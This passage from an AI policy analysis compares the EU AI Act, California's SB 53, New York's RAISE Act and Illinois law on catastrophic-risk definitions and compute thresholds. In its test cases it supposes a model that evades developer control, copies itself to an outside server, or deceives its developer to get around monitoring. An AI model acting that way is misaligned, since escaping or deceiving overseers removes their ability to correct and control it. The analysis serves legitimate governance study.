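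The writers belong to the AI safety community, so the result goes against a message that had moved them personally. But this kind of test makes people choose between messages, so it cannot show that concern about one risk reduces concern about another. It also recorded which messages people preferred, not what they later did. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will create demand for rules on AI risk in general. They might, but a parent who writes to a legislator about chatbots may get a law that covers chatbots but not weapons.

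### From opinions to laws and budgets

Findings about public concern don't settle how legislatures and funders behave, because these institutions have limited time and money. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a committee that uses eight of its 20 hearing days on weapons has 12 left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same reservation about Hoes and Gilardi's results. Those results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't show what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

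Swoboda and colleagues broke the claim about institutions into four effects that talk of existential risk is supposed to have: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

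Swoboda and colleagues found weak support for most steps in the distraction argument and concluded that the claim was "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings about extinction do. Politicians still addressed other harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses, and Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 while vetoing SB 1047. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis, which found that funding for AI ethics organisations had continued as concern about extinction grew.

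They conceded that the two concerns could compete to some extent. Executives who push for self-regulation could distract from present harms, and so could a bill that imposes duties only once AI reaches some future level of ability. Technical work can also involve trade-offs, since removing biased or toxic material from training data may do little to reduce existential risk. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so the group had some stake in the question.

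The larger weakness is that laws on both subjects can pass even when one has slowed the other. Nobody knows what California would have enacted in 2024 without SB 1047. Still, there is little sign that lawmakers are preoccupied with loss of control. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by American state committees on AI with research on how people use computers. Of the committee reports, 44% discussed misinformation and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human values, which came up in 48% of the research papers.

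Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of catastrophic risk, no longer argues that one concern distracts from the other. In remarks quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he distinguished between distracting individuals and distracting the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and said that neither kind of distraction had been borne out. He thinks the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

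### The EU's postponed rules

The EU seems at first to be a clear case of displacement. Its rules for high-risk systems cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education and border control, where people already suffer from biased or mistaken decisions. Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, the day the EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed these high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. It moved the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, to 2 August 2028.

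The regulation gives three reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply them, and starting on time would have significantly raised the cost of compliance. The European Commission presented the change as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European digital rights groups, rejects this account and blames industry lobbying, the German government and a wider push for deregulation. It does not blame concern about catastrophic risk, although these groups would have had strong reason to object if that concern had crowded out fundamental rights.

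In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens and Mistral, asked the EU to pause both sets of rules for two years, without asking it to put either set first (Euronews, 2025). A Commission spokesperson answered that there would be "no stop the clock", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, but only the general-purpose rules kept their dates.

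One likely reason is that the general-purpose rules were easier to get ready. A group of 13 independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice, with contributions from over 1,000 interested parties. The Code was late, but the law firm King & Spalding notes that it appeared three weeks before the duties began. The high-risk rules needed standards for many kinds of product and functioning authorities in 27 countries.

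The rules that went ahead and those that were delayed do not divide neatly into catastrophic and present harms, either. From the same day in August, chatbots had to tell users that they were not human and deepfakes had to carry labels, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Enforcement of the bans on manipulative AI and some kinds of social scoring also began then. The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. EDRi complains that legislators rushed these bans through the wrong procedure, but the bans plainly address present harms.

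So the postponement is poor evidence that one concern displaced the other. It does show that rules for a handful of model developers can be ready long before rules for thousands of products, and the people the slower rules are meant to protect go without that protection in the meantime. A high-risk system that first goes on sale before the new deadline can stay on sale without meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. For example, a company that launches a biased hiring tool in November 2027 could still be selling the same tool in 2035. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) warns that some of the most sensitive systems could stay outside the law permanently, and EDRi points out that the delay gives companies a reason to launch early. A legislature that wants both sets of rules to start together should commission the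 product standards first and write into the law what applies if they are late.

### California's separate laws

California's SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, and separate statutes deal with companion chatbots (programs designed to act as a friend or partner), deepfakes, privacy, fraud and workers, according to a press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The press release is not evidence of how well the laws work, but it shows that a legislature can pass a narrow law on catastrophic risk and still act on present harms. Newsom also signed the deepfake bills a year before SB 53, which is evidence against the distraction claim. A legislature that sits for only a few weeks each year might have less time for both.

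Two newer Californian laws serve both purposes. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. As the governor's office describes them, neither law is limited to catastrophic risk. California is therefore moving towards separate duties with some shared ways of checking that they are met.

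### Three structures and two cases

A legislature can write a separate regime for catastrophic risk, as SB 53 does. It can instead write one regime that covers all harms and imposes heavier duties as severity rises. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this, although it also sorts AI by use and model capability. Or it can write separate duties for each kind of harm but use the same channels for incident reports, audits and whistleblowers.

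Suppose another company builds a companion chatbot on the $800 million developer's model, and two million teenagers use it. In long conversations the model's safeguards weaken, and the chatbot starts to encourage self-harm. Each month one user in 100,000 is seriously harmed, or 20 teenagers a month and 240 a year. The same weakness lets an adult with direct access to the model get detailed help making a nerve agent. The police arrest him before he makes any, so nobody is hurt. Under the law, an incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

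| Structure | The chatbot | The weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regime for catastrophic risk | Not covered, because each incident has one victim. Other laws may apply. | Covered. The developer must test for this ability and report the failure. |
| One regime graded by severity | Middle grade if the regulator counts victims one by one, top grade if it adds up the year's 240. | Top grade, based on a forecast, because there are no victims yet. |
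| Separate duties with shared channels | The chatbot company has its own duties towards children and reports to a common office. | The developer has its own duties on weapons and reports to the same office. |

The separate regime suits the weapon case because a small specialist staff can concentrate on a few developers and keep dangerous details secret. But it misses the connection between the two cases, because the officials who hear about the nerve agent never see the complaints from parents. It may also affect what companies work on. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that addiction and the loss of skills are neglected risks of AI, suggests that companies give priority to the risks that regulations cover, though it has not measured the size of that effect. Signs of failure would include clean reports to the catastrophe regulator in a year when lawsuits over the chatbot multiply, or two agencies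 finding the same fault months apart.

The two concerns are most likely to compete under a single graded regime, because one regulator would handle both. If the regulator has 30 investigators who each work 220 days a year, it has 6,600 working days. If it receives 6,000 complaints about chatbots and each takes a day, 600 days remain for everything else, including weapons. A 10% rise in complaints would use up those days. If the regulator always takes the top grade first, the teenagers' cases wait instead. Either failure would show in the waiting times for each grade, so the law should require the regulator to publish them. The EU will face a version of this problem. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and a new regulation also makes it the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The regulation requires the Commission to give the office enough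 staff.

Shared channels would give the common office the best chance of noticing that both cases have the same cause. An engineer who discovers that safeguards fail in long conversations could report it once, without deciding whether the problem concerns children or weapons. Sharing also has a scientific basis. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers, found that AI safety research and AI ethics research have several problems in common.

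The people who work on the two concerns mostly don't collaborate with each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 and reports that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. An auditor who knows how chatbots affect teenagers may be unable to judge advice about nerve agents, so a shared registry should record what each auditor is qualified to check. Access to reports about weapons also needs to be restricted, even if one office receives all reports.

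This third structure misses any harm for which nobody has written a duty. If the model gave the same wrong advice about drugs to every hospital in the country, the common office would receive the reports but might have no power to act on them. This gap would show up as a growing number of reports that the office closes without action or passes from one agency to another.

Separate duties with shared channels are probably the best choice for a legislature that has laws on chatbots, fraud and discrimination, or is ready to pass them. The budget should reserve some investigators for catastrophic risk and some for present harms, because a shared office can develop the same queue as a single regulator. Where no such laws exist, a regime that covers only catastrophic risk would leave the 240 teenagers with whatever protection ordinary consumer and injury law gives them.

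## Defining which harms count as catastrophic

Rules that impose separate duties for catastrophic risk must define which harms are catastrophic. In California, the definition determines which dangers a developer must assess, which incidents it must report and which employee warnings the law protects. New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same wording. Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers estimate the three states represent roughly 40% of the American AI market.

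### The parts of California's definition

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

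- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition covers risks, so a developer whose model could help someone make a nerve agent may have a catastrophic risk to manage even if nobody ever tries to make one. The act has a separate test for events, called critical safety incidents, and the same facts can meet one test but not the other. The words "foreseeable and material" don't specify how likely the harm must be, which is a matter for rules on acceptable risk.

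The harm threshold excludes ordinary accidents from the law. It also equates harm to 50 people with $1 billion in damage, or $20 million per person, which is more than American agencies usually count for a life saved. Serious injuries count as much as deaths, so permanent lung damage to 51 people would meet the threshold, while 50 deaths would not.

The single-incident rule limits the law to events that investigators can date and reconstruct. But the act does not define "incident", so a court might have to decide whether ten attacks by the same group in one week are one incident or ten.

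The causal link matters because most misuse involves a criminal as well as a model. California requires only that the developer's conduct "materially contribute" to the harm. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft of SB 1047 required that the harm be "significantly more difficult to cause" without one of the large models the bill covered. Under that test, a developer could have argued that a smaller model would have given the same help.

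The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed had an extra test for harm that a human inflicts. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) attributed such harm to a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This protects developers from blame for crimes that nobody could have expected, but it also lets their lawyers contest each of the three conditions.

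The list of routes limits the law to abilities that used to require an expert. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified this limit by marginal risk. A search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can put that information together and guide the user through making a pathogen. The law does not cover equally large harms that arise by other routes, such as faulty medical advice.

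The exclusions mostly remove cases in which the model adds little. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, unless that other source is also a foundation model (the act's term for a general-purpose model). Without that condition, each developer could excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

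Falls in share prices don't count as property damage either. If they did, a minor fault at a large company could count as a catastrophe just because news of it cut the company's market value by a billion dollars. According to the Assembly committee, legislators added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and share prices while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

### Seven definitions compared

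SB 1047 used a lower damage threshold, $500 million, and referred to "mass casualties", according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. New York's RAISE Act as passed required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Governor Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The resulting compromise, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopted California's definition, which roughly halved the number of casualties required but added a requirement that they come from a single incident.

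The Illinois General Assembly chose the same figures as California, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition in the signed law "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

The EU's rules contain no such figures. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, instead names four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" with much higher figures than any of the laws.

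| Definition | Amount of harm | Causal link | Routes or named risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Caused or materially enabled | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous conduct that would be a crime; other grave harms of comparable severity |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident | Materially contributes | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks or listed crimes without human oversight; evading control |
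| RAISE Act as passed (2025) | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Caused or materially enabled | CBRN weapons; autonomous conduct that would be a crime |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois act (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No figure; a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale | Specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; any others the provider identifies |
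| OpenAI's "severe harm" (2025) | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not possible with existing tools before frontier AI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |

### Four test cases

The differences are easier to see with specific events.

| Case | SB 53 | EU definition and Code |
|---|---|---|
| A model materially helps a novice cause 60 deaths | Catastrophic if the weapon was CBRN, otherwise not | Systemic if the weapon was CBRN, otherwise a matter of judgement |
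| An autonomous cyberattack does $900 million of damage | Below the threshold | Almost certainly systemic |
| Fraud takes $2,000 from each of a million people in unrelated events | Not a single incident | Arguable |
| A developer loses control of a model and nobody is hurt | Possibly a catastrophic risk, but the developer must report the event only if the model used deception | Systemic, because no injury is necessary |

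Sixty deaths exceed California's figure, so whether the case meets the state's definition depends on the weapon. If the novice released a nerve agent after expert-level help from the model, it does, unless the same instructions were publicly available elsewhere. If he set off a homemade bomb, it does not, because the weapons provision excludes conventional explosives and the autonomous-crime provision does not apply when a human is in charge. Under the EU's rules, helping a novice get a chemical weapon is a named systemic risk whatever the number of deaths, but the provider would have to judge whether help with the bomb was a systemic risk. Sixty deaths would have been too few to meet the threshold in the RAISE Act as passed.

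A cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage would fall below the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. It would not count as a catastrophic risk that had materialized unless it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, for instance by shutting down hospitals. A large developer's safety framework would still have to address such attacks if a larger one was foreseeable. The outcome could also depend on which losses count. Suppose the $900 million consists of stolen money and ruined equipment, and businesses also lost $200 million in sales while their systems were down. The total is then $1.1 billion, but SB 53 counts only damage to or loss of property, and it is unclear whether lost sales qualify. In the EU, large-scale cyberattacks are a named risk, so nobody would need to calculate the total.

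The fraud adds up to $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but the losses come from a million unrelated events, and California counts only losses from a single incident. If human criminals ran the scams and used the model only to write messages, the fraud also fails the requirement that the model act without meaningful human oversight. The original RAISE Act could have covered the losses if the model had run the scams itself. It is unclear whether the fraud would qualify in the EU. The losses are large, and the Code lists economic security among the matters that providers should consider. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and criminals may be able to write convincing emails without one.

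The widest disagreement is over loss of control that injures no one. California counts evading control as a route to catastrophe, so the developer has to plan for it if mass harm could foreseeably follow. But a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without death or injury, the developer has to report the event only if the model deceived it to get around controls or monitoring, the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer would probably not have to report a model that copied itself to an outside server through a badly set permission without deceiving anyone.

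The original RAISE Act would have required a report of an escape like this if it provided demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The EU's Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk in itself, and its glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The EU's approach is better for learning from this case, because the next escape might not be harmless.

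### Figures or open wording

Numerical thresholds make a law predictable, and a company facing a penalty can fairly expect to know the rule in advance. But their precision is useful mainly after the harm, when a developer, a regulator and a judge can all check whether more than 50 people were seriously hurt. Before release, the developer has to apply the threshold to a forecast, and nobody can distinguish a model that might cause $900 million of damage from one that might cause $1.1 billion.

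Inflation will also make a fixed threshold gradually take in smaller disasters. If inflation is 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to several definitions every year, but "catastrophic risk" is not one of them. The agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their states' acts.

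Open wording can cover harms that the drafters did not foresee. The EU's Code tells providers to consider risks ranging from harm to public mental health to the concentration of power, and lists speed, irreversibility and the tendency to set off other risks as factors in whether a risk is systemic. But the provider makes the first judgement about which risks qualify, and it has an interest in keeping the list short. The Code's four named risks partly solve this problem, since a signatory can't leave them out.

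OpenAI's treatment of manipulation suggests that naming a risk makes a difference. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and EU requirements, and harmful manipulation is one of the framework's four risk categories. The coverage is thin, though. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no risk levels for it, but sets three for each of the other categories.

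The same document gives California's threshold as more than 50 "fatalities", omitting the serious injuries that the statute also counts. OpenAI includes the figure only as part of a broader definition, but the mistake shows that a company can change what even a simple numerical threshold covers when restating it.

A drafter can use both named risks and figures. Named risks work well for deciding what developers must assess before release, when nobody knows how large the harm would be. Figures are better for deciding whether an event that has already happened triggers a particular penalty or power.

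### How high to set the figures

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is about 40 times California's in number of people and 200 times in dollars, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. None of the four test cases comes near it. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards deal with many lesser harms.

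That is a reasonable way to divide a specialist team's time, but it assumes someone can tell in advance which abilities lead to the larger disaster, and often nobody can. Whether a pathogen kills 60 people or 60,000 may depend more on the strain and how quickly doctors recognise it than on how much the model helped. A low threshold therefore covers many of the same dangerous abilities as a high one, and leaves less room to argue that the worst outcome is far-fetched.

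The right threshold also depends on what happens when a risk crosses it. California mostly requires developers to write plans, publish information and report incidents, and a low threshold is reasonable when the duties are this light. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halting further development if a model reaches the most dangerous level of ability before adequate safeguards exist, and so drastic a step justifies a higher threshold. One law could use both, for example 50 casualties for duties to assess and report, and 1,000 for an order to withhold a model.

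A broader definition can favor developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026 and separate from the act that became law, would free developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. Under a law like that, lowering the figures that define a critical harm could leave more victims unable to sue.

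### Harm that builds up gradually

A single-incident rule leaves out harm that comes in small amounts, however large the total. The 240 teenagers whom the companion chatbot harms in a year are nearly five times California's threshold, but each is a separate incident. OpenAI's framework has a similar limit, because the company closely tracks an ability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. In the EU's Code, speed is one factor among several, so slow harm can qualify.

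The rule is needed mainly because so many people use these models. If 500 million people use one, and its bad advice contributes to one serious injury a year for every five million of them, the total is 100 injuries a year. Without some limit, every popular model would count as a catastrophic risk, and a law meant for a few extreme dangers would become a general product safety law.

Slow harms are also difficult to test for. A developer can check before release whether its model gives useful instructions for a nerve agent, but not whether ten years of use will weaken trust in elections. OpenAI similarly thinks that monitoring after release can address influence operations better than testing beforehand.

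One objection to the rule is that a $2 billion loss is just as large when it comes from a million savings accounts as when it comes from one bank. AI also makes this kind of harm more likely, because software can easily repeat a small act a million times. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative view, many smaller harms can create the conditions for a catastrophe.

The original RAISE Act shows that a law can limit which harms count without requiring them to come from a single incident. Bad medical advice would not have counted under it, however many people it injured, because the harm had to involve a CBRN weapon or autonomous conduct that would be a crime. A drafter could therefore keep California's routes to harm and extend "a single incident" to include any series of incidents within 12 months caused by the same behaviour of the same model. If an AI agent stole $600 million in March and $500 million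 in June by the same method, the total of $1.1 billion would then count.

This definition would exclude frauds by unrelated criminals and harm to the teenagers, who need the separate duties on chatbots. It would also exclude slow damage to employment or public trust, which government agencies are better placed to monitor than any one developer. Courts would have to decide what counts as the same behaviour, but the present wording already requires them to decide what counts as one incident.

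## Choosing which models and companies the rules cover

A company needs to know whether a law applies to it before it releases a model, and preferably before it trains one. At that stage nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so a definition of catastrophe can't determine whether the law applies. Laws therefore impose duties only above coverage thresholds, which are set levels of computing power, revenue or ability. Most of these are rough proxies for danger, and each leaves a company some way to avoid being covered.

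### Four possible tests

A training compute threshold takes little extra work to apply because developers have to budget for compute anyway. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. They tell providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The data centre's operator may also be able to check the figure. A company can stay under the threshold by getting the same ability from fewer operations, or by counting operations in a way that lowers the total. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

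Revenue is even easier to measure, since accountants already do it. California uses it to set how much a developer must do. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has to report incidents and publish a short report with each new model, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The total includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the extra duties by moving its sales to a sister firm. But a developer that has raised billions of dollars from investors and has no product yet only has to report incidents and publish the short reports.

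Legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). New York also moved to revenue when its amendments dropped a compute-based definition of large developers, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

Measured capability is closest to what legislators care about, but testing it is expensive, and the results come late because testing can't start until the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a company whose duties begin when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. Outside testers would help if the law lets them in before anyone knows whether it applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer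 and colleagues, 2025), the final report of Newsom's working group, cites an earlier New York policy on AI under which companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope, and many did nothing.

The fourth test is a regulator's decision. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria include test results, the size of the model and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A company can't easily design a model to avoid this test. But the Commission needs staff and evidence for each case, and the duties start only when it informs the provider. By then, millions of people may be using the model.

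Providers of models above the EU threshold can seek an exemption by arguing that their model is not among the most advanced. They bear the burden of proof, their duties continue while the Commission decides, and they can't cite their safeguards as grounds for exemption. The standard's weakness is that it is relative. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time, so a model that can help someone make a nerve agent could become exempt because rivals have released better ones, even though it is no safer than before.

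### The invented model and its smaller copy

The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on its way forward through the model, and about four more when the training program works backwards to correct the parameters. Only the active parameters count. The $800 million developer's model has 400 billion active parameters and 100 trillion training tokens:

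6 × 400 billion × 100 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations

A training run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations is 24 times the EU threshold and 2.4 times the American one. The Commission also accepts an estimate based on the hardware. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would reach the same total in about 139 days.

Now suppose the developer trains a second model, with 30 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens of text that the large model generated. This is a form of distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a large "teacher". Training the student takes 6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. Generating the text takes more, 2 × 400 billion × 20 trillion = 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The teacher only runs forward, which takes two operations per parameter for each token,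 but it is much larger than the student.

| What goes into the total | Running total | EU (threshold 10²⁵) | California (threshold 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Counts; below | Counts; below |
| Writing the training text | 1.96 × 10²⁵ | Counts if the text is not public; above | Not mentioned; below in any case |
| The teacher's own training | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | Does not count | Not mentioned; would be above |

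The EU rules therefore cover the student, but only because the Commission counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including text that the developer discards. If the teacher wrote 8 trillion tokens and the developer kept a tenth of them, filling the rest of the training set from the web, the student would still reach the threshold. If the developer published the synthetic text, the computing behind it would no longer count, but rivals could then use the data. The Commission also treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make the boundary hard to draw, so it could perhaps argue that the developer's own student is not a new model.

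SB 53, in AGORA's copy, counts compute from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data or distillation. Read literally, it does not treat the student model as a frontier model. The developer is still a large frontier developer because of the teacher model, but its safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it can leave out the student. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) suggests that California may have to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. That would work for this developer, which knows the figure, but would be much harder to apply to a company that distilled somebody else's model.

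New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the student's own training costs almost exactly $5 million, so whether the act covered the student could have depended on chip prices or on whether the cost of writing the text counted. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amended act defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ threshold alone.

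### Companies that modify someone else's model

Thousands of companies adapt other companies' models, and few legislators want to treat each of them as a frontier developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the invented model, this threshold is 8 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, but its technical documentation only has to cover the changes.

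If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model falls to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example that is 24 times lower, so the original developer's secrecy could bring its customers under the law. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the threshold at present, and removing a model's safeguards could take far less compute. The Commission could still act in such a case, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but the company would have had little warning.

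California's law is less clear about whether a company that fine-tunes a model must count the computing power used in its original training. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service and the state counted the original training, Airbnb might qualify as a large frontier developer. If the state left the original training out, companies could build products near the frontier on open models without any duties. The statute's definition of a developer seems to favour leaving it out, since it refers to a person who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power, and Airbnb would have used a tiny fraction of it. Curl would count both the original training and the fine-tuning, but cover only companies with a substantial business in developing AI.

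### Why compute tracks danger less well than it did

Compute became the standard test because for years it predicted a model's abilities quite well. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could watch who was buying computing resources, roughly forecast what the next model would be able to do, and concentrate on a few large companies. Those forecasts become less accurate as improvements come from sources other than compute. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls these improvements "non-model gains" and describes three main kinds.

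Inference gains come from letting a finished model do more computing on each question. With one such technique, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. The student model in the hypothetical example could make about 13 attempts with the computing its teacher uses for one answer of the same length, and none of that computing counts towards any threshold.

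Systems gains come from the software around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of this kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. People outside the company that developed a model can build these systems too. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex one around Anthropic's Claude Code. Once somebody knows how to build such a system, the method can spread freely.

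Asset gains come from things the developer never had, such as classified data or unpublished research on pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. If such data helped as much with weapons development, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform as well on that task as one trained with 10²⁷. However, few people have such data.

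Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in what regulators scrutinize. Still, they recommend adding rules on systems, companies, AI agents and cloud computing, and don't recommend dropping rules on models. Their examples also support keeping some compute test. o3-mini was a small model, so matching it doesn't mean matching the best models, and elaborate software often helps strong models more than weak ones. Compute is still a reasonable sign that a model deserves attention, though a low figure is no longer good evidence that the model is harmless.

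A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and the law starts to cover models well behind the frontier. Better methods also produce the same ability with fewer operations. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations will achieve in about four and a half years what 10²⁶ achieve now.

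Someone therefore has to update the threshold, and legislators disagree about who should. The Commission can change the EU threshold itself. In California, legislators removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, the California Department of Technology took public comments until June 2026 and must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. AB 1, a bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would lower the state's threshold to 10²⁵, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That change alone would not cover the student model, because its own training uses less compute than the new threshold.

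### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies based on their characteristics. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. They argue that counting compute will get harder. A legislature would have to decide whether failed training runs count, how to treat models that keep learning after release, and whether a new model's total includes the compute of an older model that produced its design. Different states could give different answers. The list of companies at the frontier also changes much more slowly than the list of models.

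Ball and Ramakrishnan's stronger argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a poorly guarded training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A capable AI agent with no knowledge of pathogens might work with a weaker model that has that knowledge. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's own processes can quickly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a manufacturer's actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

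This approach would close the gap that distillation creates in the hypothetical developer's case, because a duty on the company could apply to everything it builds, including the distilled student model.

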